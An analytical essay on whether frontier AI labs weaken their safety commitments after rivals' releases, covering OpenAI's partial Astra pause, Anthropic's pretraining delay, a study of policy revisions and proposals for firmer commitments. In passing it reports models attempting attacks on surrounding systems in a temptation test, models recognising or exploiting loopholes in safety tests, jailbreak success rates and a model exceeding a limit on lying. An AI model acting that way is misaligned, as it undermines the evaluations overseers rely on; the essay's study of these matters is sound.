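Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed. It never halted all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, and describes this as what the framework required, although the framework required a halt.

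By OpenAI's own practice, the rule for Critical models applied from 7 August. OpenAI had only failed to rule Critical out on that date, and it could argue that this was not enough for the rule to apply, but in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out.

OpenAI's better defence is that it had promised to halt only until it had specified the safeguards, and it listed new controls the same day. On this reading, the halt ended almost as soon as it began, and work could continue wherever the controls were in place. Testing is also part of development, and OpenAI could hardly have found out whether Astra was Critical without running it.

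This works well for the tests but less well for the training. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. It had not finished, yet it continued smaller training runs. Anyone who read the word "halt" in 2025 would have expected those to stop too. OpenAI read its promise more narrowly than the wording supports. Still, this reading was much less convenient for OpenAI than the one it had chosen for the misalignment safeguards in February, because this time a lot of work stopped.

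In the middle of the pause, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework because upcoming models called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. Constantin reports that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The timing gave reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. But OpenAI rated and released Astra under the old text. If the next version drops the promise to halt, that will suggest OpenAI found even a partial pause too burdensome to repeat.

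OpenAI also wrote the safeguards standard for Critical models, and 25 days after the first warning it judged that it had met that standard. In results published on 1 September, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in 12 in the jailbreak tests, and OpenAI was relying on other safeguards to catch those. The announcement set no pass mark for any of these tests, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra had come to failing.

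### Astra's release

OpenAI promised to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at launch and to extend them later to vetted defenders. Everyone else would get a more cautious version. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

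The delay does not seem to have driven customers away. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was straining OpenAI's computers so much that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI's complaint about cost is still believable, because much of that cost fell on research for later models.

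Anthropic's Fable 5 had been back on sale since 1 July, so OpenAI had a strong competitor throughout the pause. But none of OpenAI's three announcements mentions a rival's launch in those weeks, and there is no sign that one hurried the restart. OpenAI followed its own interpretation of an expensive rule under ordinary competition. This case does not show how it would have behaved if Google or Anthropic had released a model equal to Astra in mid-August.

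### What Anthropic delayed

News reports differed on whether Anthropic had paused a release or training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in releases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release in its headline but to training in its text.

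Amodei's essay describes several delays in different passages, which led to the confusion. The six weeks apply only to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the passage about pretraining, and Johnson quotes the one about releases.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
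| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No period given | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To slow down AI that improves itself |

There was a pause in releases, as reported, but Johnson got its length wrong. Amodei set no end date. When the pause ends depends on the quality of the classifiers, which only Anthropic can judge.

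Anthropic announced the pretraining delay after deciding on it but before most of it had passed. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, the run was originally due to begin on 20 November at the earliest, so rivals still had weeks to release a strong model when the essay came out. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and he has given no condition under which it would start sooner. If a rival surprises Anthropic in December, it will be fairly easy to see whether the start date moves.

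The 14-day wait is less demanding than it sounds. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it begins after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier". Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's improvements. If Anthropic trained three such models a year, its researchers would spend a total of 42 days working with the older model.

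A rival's release could also affect whether Anthropic has to wait, depending on what "advances the frontier" means. If it means a model better than any other company's, a strong enough release by OpenAI or Google would leave Anthropic's next model behind the frontier and exempt from the wait. The commitment would be much stronger if the phrase meant a model better than Anthropic's own earlier ones, because rivals couldn't affect that comparison. Anthropic could clarify the meaning in one sentence.

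### A delay without a promise

Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, so it was not keeping a promise when it delayed training. In the essay, Amodei calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic's written commitments became weaker during 2026, while its behaviour, at least in this respect, became more cautious. But Anthropic can also end a voluntary delay at any time without breaking its policy.

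Amodei cites earlier restraint as evidence that Anthropic can be trusted with this freedom. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his October claim that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. That slightly overstates the delay, since the public got a model of that class 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had one.

An older example may be more informative. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Claude went on sale in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, so the delay probably continued through the biggest surprise release. ChatGPT may also have prompted Anthropic to end the delay. Anthropic had no safety framework at the time, and only Amodei's word supports safety as the reason for the delay.

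### Short pauses, and possibly empty ones

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A delay also sets a lab back further when progress is faster. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week pause would lose as much progress as a 12-week pause would have the year before.

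Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model's training, and its staff could keep improving its existing models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and would now use its computing power for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake delay.

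Outside evaluators would be a better check on the delay than hoping for a whistleblower. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators, including METR, with access close to an employee's. They could compare the training schedule from before the decision with what happened afterwards. If pretraining was always scheduled to start in January, the delay was empty. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. That sacrifice would be hard to explain if the delay were only for show.

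### Embarrassment, critics and investors

OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence about its framework because it followed the July breach, a serious public embarrassment. OpenAI would probably have stopped some training after the breach whatever the framework required, and the two-week pause falls into that category. OpenAI replies that the Astra finding was separate and that Astra had no part in the breach. This is a fair answer for the measures of 7 August, which closely match the framework's concerns. But the same people imposed both sets of measures within a few weeks, under heavy scrutiny, and it is impossible to say how strictly they would have treated Astra under less scrutiny.

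Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay. The company had other reasons to want to look careful. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If the delay was partly a response to these critics, Anthropic's motives were less pure than the essay suggests. It would also mean that a damaged reputation can push a lab to slow down, which Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on.

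Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. On the day of the essay they rose 15.9% and closed at $106.45. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price, so the rise does not show that the delay cost nothing. The company had just raised $81 billion and could afford to wait. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances with a pause in mind, and by November 2026 it was in a far better position to keep that promise than most of its competitors.

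### Labs near the lead

OpenAI and Anthropic were both near the front of the race, where waiting is easiest. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a leader might slow down but never stop. In his example, very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would give up the 80% chance for the 60% one. It would gain from slowing down only if it kept its lead.

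The numbers are his own illustration, but Amodei reasons in a similar way. He calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The argument depends on whether the 80% is right. Someone who thinks Anthropic's chances are no better than its rivals' would see no loss if it stopped.

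Mowshowitz is close to that position. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that by racing it leads others to race too. He accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but not always. In February he said that a long and costly pause would prove him wrong, and a six-week delay before one stage of training is at best a small step towards that.

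If Dearnaley's account is right, the labs could delay because they had a lead, which a rival's surprise release would shrink or remove. The delays therefore provide little reassurance that labs would hold back after such a release. The most convincing evidence would be a lab that waited even though it had just fallen behind.

### Asking rivals to wait too

Each company also called on its rivals to slow down. Amodei did so in an essay in September, and Siddiqui reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the same month that he was considering a voluntary pause with other labs. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). At about the time of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published another call for shared limits, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared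 safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI described its decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind.

A sceptic could see this as an attempt to burden rivals, and the choice of measure lends that view some support. Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, or tokens, and so have lower perplexity per token.

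Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total error of 600 units. If one divides the page into 500 tokens and the other into 750, their average errors per token are 1.2 and 0.8. The second model looks more advanced and would hit a fixed limit sooner, so a naive version of OpenAI's proposal would restrain Anthropic first. Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements", and measuring error per word or per character would remove the problem, so this looks more like a fixable flaw than an attempt to trap Anthropic.

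The timing also attracted suspicion. Johnson points out that Amodei's proposals came less than a month after midterm elections in which voters had turned against the AI industry, with a new Democratic majority promising to regulate it. A company that expects rules has good reason to help write them. Anthropic's self-interest is real, but it isn't an argument against the proposals, because a sincere lab would ask for much the same thing. If holding back alone puts a lab at a disadvantage, a lab that has just held back will want its competitors to do the same, and everyone is safer if they do.

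In the autumn, Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals for pacing the industry, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts a "reality check" on how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

Anthropic has given a rough idea of how much difference an agreement would make. Amodei wants the law to require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which it calls a first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Some of the gap may reflect the practical problems of a new procedure. But by its chief executive's own figures, a safety-minded lab near the front of the race will wait less than a quarter as long as he thinks every lab should, while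 its rivals remain free to carry on.

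## What the cases prove about cause

The table pairs each change with the rival release most likely to have prompted it. In the last column, "lab" means the company itself cited competition, and "insiders" means its staff or internal documents did. "Dates" means only the timing suggests a link, and "against" means the evidence points to another cause.

| Rival's release | What the other lab did | Days later | Form | Evidence |
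|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Google eased its launch reviews | Up to 31 | Narrower reading | Insiders |
| Google I/O, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week | 1 day before | Less testing | Insiders |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 Jan 2025 | OpenAI sold deep research before publishing its system card | 13 | Late report | Dates |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | 26 | Narrower reading | Dates |
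| No single release | OpenAI cut testing to days, by April 2025 | – | Less testing | Insiders |
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 | 84 | Narrower reading | Dates |
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI rewrote its framework and added a competitor clause | 85 | Looser text | Lab |
| OpenAI's o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard | 28 | Looser text | Against |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | xAI released a model that exceeded its limit on lying | About 21 | Broken promise | Against |
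| GPT-5 | Google added a competitor clause | 46 | Looser text | Dates |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward | 23 | None shown | Insiders |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI went without misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | Narrower reading | Against |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google updated Deep Think without a model card | 7 | Narrower reading | Dates |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | 5 | Looser text | Lab |
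| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Apr 2026 | Meta published a mostly stricter framework | 1 | Stronger text | Against |
| Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users | 7 | Limited access | Against |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Google narrowed its duty to reassess updated models | 10 | Looser text | Dates |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | xAI removed its numerical limit on lying | 21 | Looser text | Dates |
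| Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra | 22 | Held back | Against |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first | 176 | Limited access | Dates |
| No single release | Anthropic delayed training its next model | – | Held back | Against |

Google's response to ChatGPT is the only case in which inside evidence connects a weaker safety practice to a surprise release. It is also the oldest case, from before any lab had a safety framework. Insiders tied two other changes to particular events. One of those events was Google's conference, whose date everyone knew. The other change was to the launch date of GPT-5.2, and nobody has shown that OpenAI tested that model less. The two labs that cited competition referred to rivals in general, not to a particular release.

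Kimi K3 is a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot offered it online on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, 11 days before OpenAI paused work on Astra. This large open release didn't stop OpenAI from holding back, although nothing suggests that OpenAI saw K3 as a serious threat, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

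Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon is the closest any large rival has come to copying Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. DemandSphere (2026), a company that tracks model releases, reports that Google launched Argon on 30 September for trusted cyber defenders, with paying customers to follow. By then the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had restricted Astra's hacking tools, so Google had more recent reasons than Mythos to restrict Argon.

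The table can't show how often rivals' releases weaken commitments. Most of these cases are known because a journalist or campaigner thought something had gone wrong. A lab that kept to its testing schedule after a rival's launch would rarely have made the news.

### How often labs weaken their written promises

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, avoided this problem for the written policies by collecting every public version he could find from all 12 developers with a framework. Seven had revised theirs. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

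Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Counting all of these as improvements lowers the 75% figure to 48%, but adding a promise to publish a report hardly makes up for deleting a promise to pause.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed and in which direction. Zhu left out xAI's revisions because xAI published no accounts of them. For 252 of the 392 material changes counted (64%), the developer's account was not enough to tell. In 134 of those cases the developer mentioned the general subject, and in the other 118 it left the change out. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI's list of 12 changes omitted a new footnote under which models fine-tuned or distilled from one below its High threshold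 ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Most of this gap comes from vague descriptions, because developers omitted similar shares of each entirely (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings). Changelog writers may be keener to describe changes they are proud of, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had 86 material changes. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It explained at length why it was giving up promises to act alone, but it did not clearly identify 58 of the changes. It did not mention 27 of those at all, including one that removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a redline for version 3.1 that marked all five material changes.

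These figures mainly provide a baseline. If three-quarters of changed commitments become weaker anyway, a weakening soon after a rival's launch is little evidence that the launch caused it. Labs were also weakening commitments before most of the cases here. In October 2024, three months before R1, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 47 of the 57 commitments it materially changed. For models that needed ASL-3 protection, it replaced part of its pause commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog.

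The study has serious limits. Zhu did not test whether revisions followed rivals' releases. He designed the rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the material independently. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did much of the first coding and all of the repeat coding. There is no sign that they favoured Anthropic, since version 3.0 of its policy has one of the highest weakening rates in the study. Two other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu about which commitments had weakened, but much less about whether developers had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, so the 64% is less certain than the 75%. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out such mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

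In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked instead at how much the policies promised, scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

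Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had lost strength or precision without a clear justification. They warned that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could weaken standards together. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other industries help to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The companies' low scores matter for the question of cause because a lab with few precise promises can cut its testing a great deal without breaking or rewriting any of them, so counting changes in wording won't reveal those cuts.

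### Why dates prove little

Rivals' launches are so frequent that when a lab weakens a promise days after one, the timing is weak evidence that the launch was the cause. Critics often cite such timing. If rivals' releases arrive at random at a rate of *r* per day, the chance that a random date falls within *w* days after one is 1 − exp(−*rw*). For a 30-day window, that chance is 71% with 15 releases a year and 28% with four.

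A count of real launches can replace these invented rates. A short list of the main ones from January 2025 to June 2026 has 20 entries:

- **OpenAI (9):** GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6
- **Google (4):** Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, the Deep Think update and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- **Anthropic (4):** Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5
- **Others (3):** DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark

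Anthropic therefore faced 16 rival launches in 18 months, or nearly 11 a year. The true number was higher, because the list leaves out several full releases. It also leaves out smaller models and updates, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1, which the research group Epoch AI records.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports how often eight leading labs improved their results on major benchmarks. The median gap between improvements ranged from 2.57 months for the fastest lab to 4.75 months for the slowest. At those speeds, seven rivals would produce between 18 and 33 improvements a year. This is a rough upper estimate of their launches, since not every improvement is a separate launch.

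True shocks are much rarer, with three in 18 months. R1 and Gemini 3 qualify because OpenAI changed its plans in response, and Mythos Preview arguably does too.

| What counts as a rival's release | Number a year | Chance that a random date falls within 30 days after one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rate for all releases | 15 | 71% |
| Invented rate for shocks | 4 | 28% |
| Anthropic's rivals on the short list | 11 | 58% |
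| Benchmark advances by seven rivals | 18–33 | 77–93% |
| The three shocks | 2 | 15% |

Zhu gives dates for 15 revisions by the five big American labs between February 2025 and July 2026, not counting an xAI redraft that changed one commitment. Thirteen came within 30 days after a rival's launch on the short list. The exceptions were Google's version 3.0, which came 46 days after GPT-5, and Anthropic's version 3.3, which came 33 days after GPT-5.5.

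Whether 13 out of 15 is more than chance would produce depends on how many launches one counts. At the short list's rates, adjusted for each lab's own launches, chance would produce about nine, and 13 or more only about 2% of the time. But the short list clearly counts too few launches, and at the higher rates from the benchmark data, chance would produce between 11 and 14.

Three of the 15 revisions came within 30 days after a rival's shock, about one more than expected by chance. They were Google's version 2.0 after R1, and Meta's new framework and Google's version 3.1 after Mythos. Zhu didn't code the first, but in the other two, the labs strengthened or added more commitments than they weakened. In five of the revisions Zhu coded, most of the changed commitments became weaker. All five came at least 84 days after the latest shock from a rival.

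This counts against the idea that labs quickly rewrite their policies when a rival surprises them. It doesn't rule out a slower effect, because a rewrite can take months. A longer window wouldn't solve this, because too many dates would fall inside it by chance. For Anthropic, 93% of random dates fall within 90 days after a launch on the short list, and even with only two shocks a year, 39% would.

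### Other explanations

The revision dates fit the labs' own launches better than their rivals' launches. OpenAI published its second framework one day before o3. Anthropic published version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4, version 3.1 five days before Mythos Preview and version 3.3 two weeks before Fable 5. Meta published its framework alongside Muse Spark. In total, five of the 15 revisions came alongside a major launch by the same lab or within the two weeks before it. Random timing would produce about one such case. Doubling the number of launches, to allow for those missing from the short list, would raise that to only two or three.

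A lab preparing a launch has test results and knows which promises will soon be hard to keep. It may also find it convenient to publish several documents together. Rivals may still matter indirectly, since a surprise release like Gemini 3 can bring forward the launch that makes a promise hard to keep.

Some thresholds proved unworkable. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. Labs don't always respond by loosening a promise. In 2025, several labs released models with extra safeguards after inconclusive tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Testing problems explain only some of the changes to labs' commitments. Of the roughly 480 material changes in Zhu's study, including additions, 134 concerned thresholds or test methods, 86 governance and 47 disclosure. A lab can keep its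 governance and disclosure promises whether or not its biology tests work.

New laws can also lead labs to weaken their promises. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, saying in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice requires a yearly assessment, so Microsoft appears to have lowered its standard to the legal minimum. A law that punishes broken promises also gives a lab a reason to delete promises it may not keep. But weakening was just as common before California's law took effect in January 2026, with a share of 78% in earlier revisions and 72% in later ones.

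The political climate only partly explains why labs weakened their commitments. Washington's turn towards competitiveness affected all the American labs, yet six weeks after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Meta strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened. Anthropic also revised its commitments in October 2024, while Biden's executive order on AI was still in force. Politics better explains why labs stopped expecting help from governments, and Anthropic itself cited it to explain this.

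OpenAI attributed its shorter tests to automation. That would explain how a lab ran the same tests in fewer days, but not why it never ran tests it had promised or published a system card late. Automation also doesn't give staff more time to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before launch. It criticises past releases that left only hours or days, but relies on the Financial Times and Washington Post investigations of OpenAI for those cases, so it adds no independent evidence that testing shrank.

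Several of these causes probably acted together. A lab could fall behind on its safeguards, see a law coming and worry about rivals all in the same month, and its managers might not know which had led them to weaken a commitment.

### Evidence from races elsewhere

Structural biologists also race, and they leave much better records. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, where every structure has dates and objective quality scores. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition lowers research quality.

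They first predicted how often scientists would cite work on each protein, using only what was known before the project began. Proteins near the top of this ranking were 60% more likely to attract a race than those near the bottom. Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To test whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care much less about being first. If difficulty explained the poor quality, their work on important proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered far less. The difference between the two kinds of team implies that competition cut the time scientists took to finish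 important structures by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

In an experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a randomly chosen group that another team was very probably working on the same thing. Those scientists said they would finish in 11 months, while the others said 17. They also planned only 3.4% less checking, such as repeating key experiments. Competition can therefore shorten a planned schedule by about a third while reducing planned checks by much less, although the scientists may have understated how many checks they would skip.

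Hill and Stein, who studied another field, argue that for competition to lower quality, coming second must carry a real penalty and more time must produce better work. AI labs meet the first condition, and the penalty need not be very large. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein's earlier study of that other field, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The second condition holds for human trials but less well for automated tests.

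The study applies less well to surprise releases. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists can't see one another's progress and hurry because an unknown team might be ahead. That resembles the steady pressure Kaplan described when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. A surprise release removes some of that uncertainty, which can make a lab hurry more or less. Mistakes in AI can also be harder to undo. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at a cost of billions of dollars, but a lab can't take back model weights it has published.

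Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, come closer to testing how people respond when a rival moves. They paired volunteers in a game in which each player repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

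The researchers had predicted that players would take fewer risks when the maximum danger was higher, and that cautious people would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked again at the results, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, this raised the odds by about 80%, which would increase a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

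These findings came from a search done after the original predictions failed, so they need to be replicated. The players were also reacting to an opponent's unsafe choice, whereas a lab that sees a strong new model usually doesn't know how its rival tested it. If the result applies to labs at all, it suggests that reports of a competitor cutting corners may weaken safety commitments more than the competitor's success does.

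### A study that could separate the causes

Hill and Stein had a comparison group that cared little about winning. No frontier lab is like that, but labs are at different stages when a rival makes a surprise release. A lab in the last weeks of testing a model can be compared with one that launched the week before, because only the first can still cut its testing short. The timing of the release is close to random from the first lab's point of view, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

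To estimate how much a rival's surprise release shortened testing, a researcher would need the evaluation period each lab planned before the release and the period it then allowed. Suppose labs plan 30 working days of tests but get 27 in quiet months because models arrive late. If a rival's release comes during testing and they get only 18, it has probably shortened testing by nine days rather than 12. This comparison also helps separate the release's effect from those of new laws and politics, which affect launches in quiet months too, and of better automated tests, which the plan would already take into account. The researcher would also need to compare models at a similar distance from a capability threshold, because labs test harder when a model is close to one.

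Besides counting days, the researcher should record which tests the lab ran, how long staff had to weigh the results, when the lab published the system card, and how long outsiders had the model. The researcher could compare outsiders' access with the EU's code of practice, which, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, so many labs would have little outside testing to cut.

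Choosing the shocks after seeing the results would ruin the study. Capability scores could help define shocks in advance, but the scores are too imprecise to use alone. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155 (range 153 to 163) and Gemini 3 Flash at 151 (range 146 to 158). The ranges overlap even though the models came out two months apart. It would be better to have lab staff record each month how strong they expect their rivals' next models to be. A shock would then be a release that beat those forecasts by an agreed margin.

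The biggest problem is that there are far too few cases for a statistical result. The five American labs and the three shocks of 2025 and early 2026 give 13 pairs of a shock and a rival lab. A pair is useful only if the rival had a model in final testing when the shock came. If that is true about a third of the time, only about four of the pairs are useful. Ten years at the same rate would give fewer than 30 useful pairs.

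There are so few cases that the records of each one matter more than the number of cases. Labs already have dated testing plans and messages about changes to those plans, and embedded evaluators may be able to see some of these records.

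## How to write commitments that survive a rival's release

Most of the promises that failed between 2022 and 2026 were worded loosely enough for the lab to argue that it had kept them. Google never said how long it would test Bard, and OpenAI never precisely defined a frontier model. Better drafting would fix some of this with little effort. Beyond that, a lab needs stronger remedies that are much harder to get: outsiders who can see whether it keeps its word, laws that penalize breaking it, or rules that bind its rivals too.

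### Five changes to the text

The simplest change is to require that testers have the finished model for a minimum number of working days before its public release. Twenty is a reasonable minimum, because the EU's code of practice treats it as appropriate for most outside evaluations. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for about a week before launching it on 13 May 2024. If testers got the model on 6 May, a minimum of 20 working days would have moved the launch to 4 June, three weeks after the Google conference that OpenAI reportedly wanted to upstage.

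Labs have already tried several ways around such a rule. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and ran some tests on unfinished checkpoints. So the rule should cover any model the public can use, and the testing period should start when testers get the version that will be released. This is practical, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

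The cost is highest just after a rival's release. Twenty working days is close to the extra month of testing that cost the invented lab $340 million after its rival's launch, compared with $40 million before it. Testing under the rule also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A second evaluation period before heavy internal use would help, but it would slow the lab's own research.

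A notice period stops a lab from loosening a rule just before the rule applies. With 60 days' notice, the narrower security standard that Anthropic published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 July, so Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have had to meet the old standard. The same notice period would have stopped OpenAI from judging o3 under a framework that was one day old. A lab could still get around the notice period by loosening its rules long before it needs to.

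To prevent that, a lab can release each model under the version of its safety policy that was in force when training began. This would have mattered most for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff got an early version of the model on the day the company dropped its pause commitment, so training had begun under the old policy. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos against the old thresholds for automating AI research, and to pause if the model crossed one without the required safeguards.

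Labs build new models on old ones, so it isn't always clear when training begins, and a lab could pick whichever start date suits it. Any stricter version of a commitment should therefore apply immediately. A lab can also reinterpret a commitment without changing its text, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could promise to publish such reinterpretations and to give the same notice before relying on one that lowers a duty. Under these rules, a badly designed test could bind a lab for a model's whole development, so someone outside the company should be able to waive a rule that is plainly mistaken.

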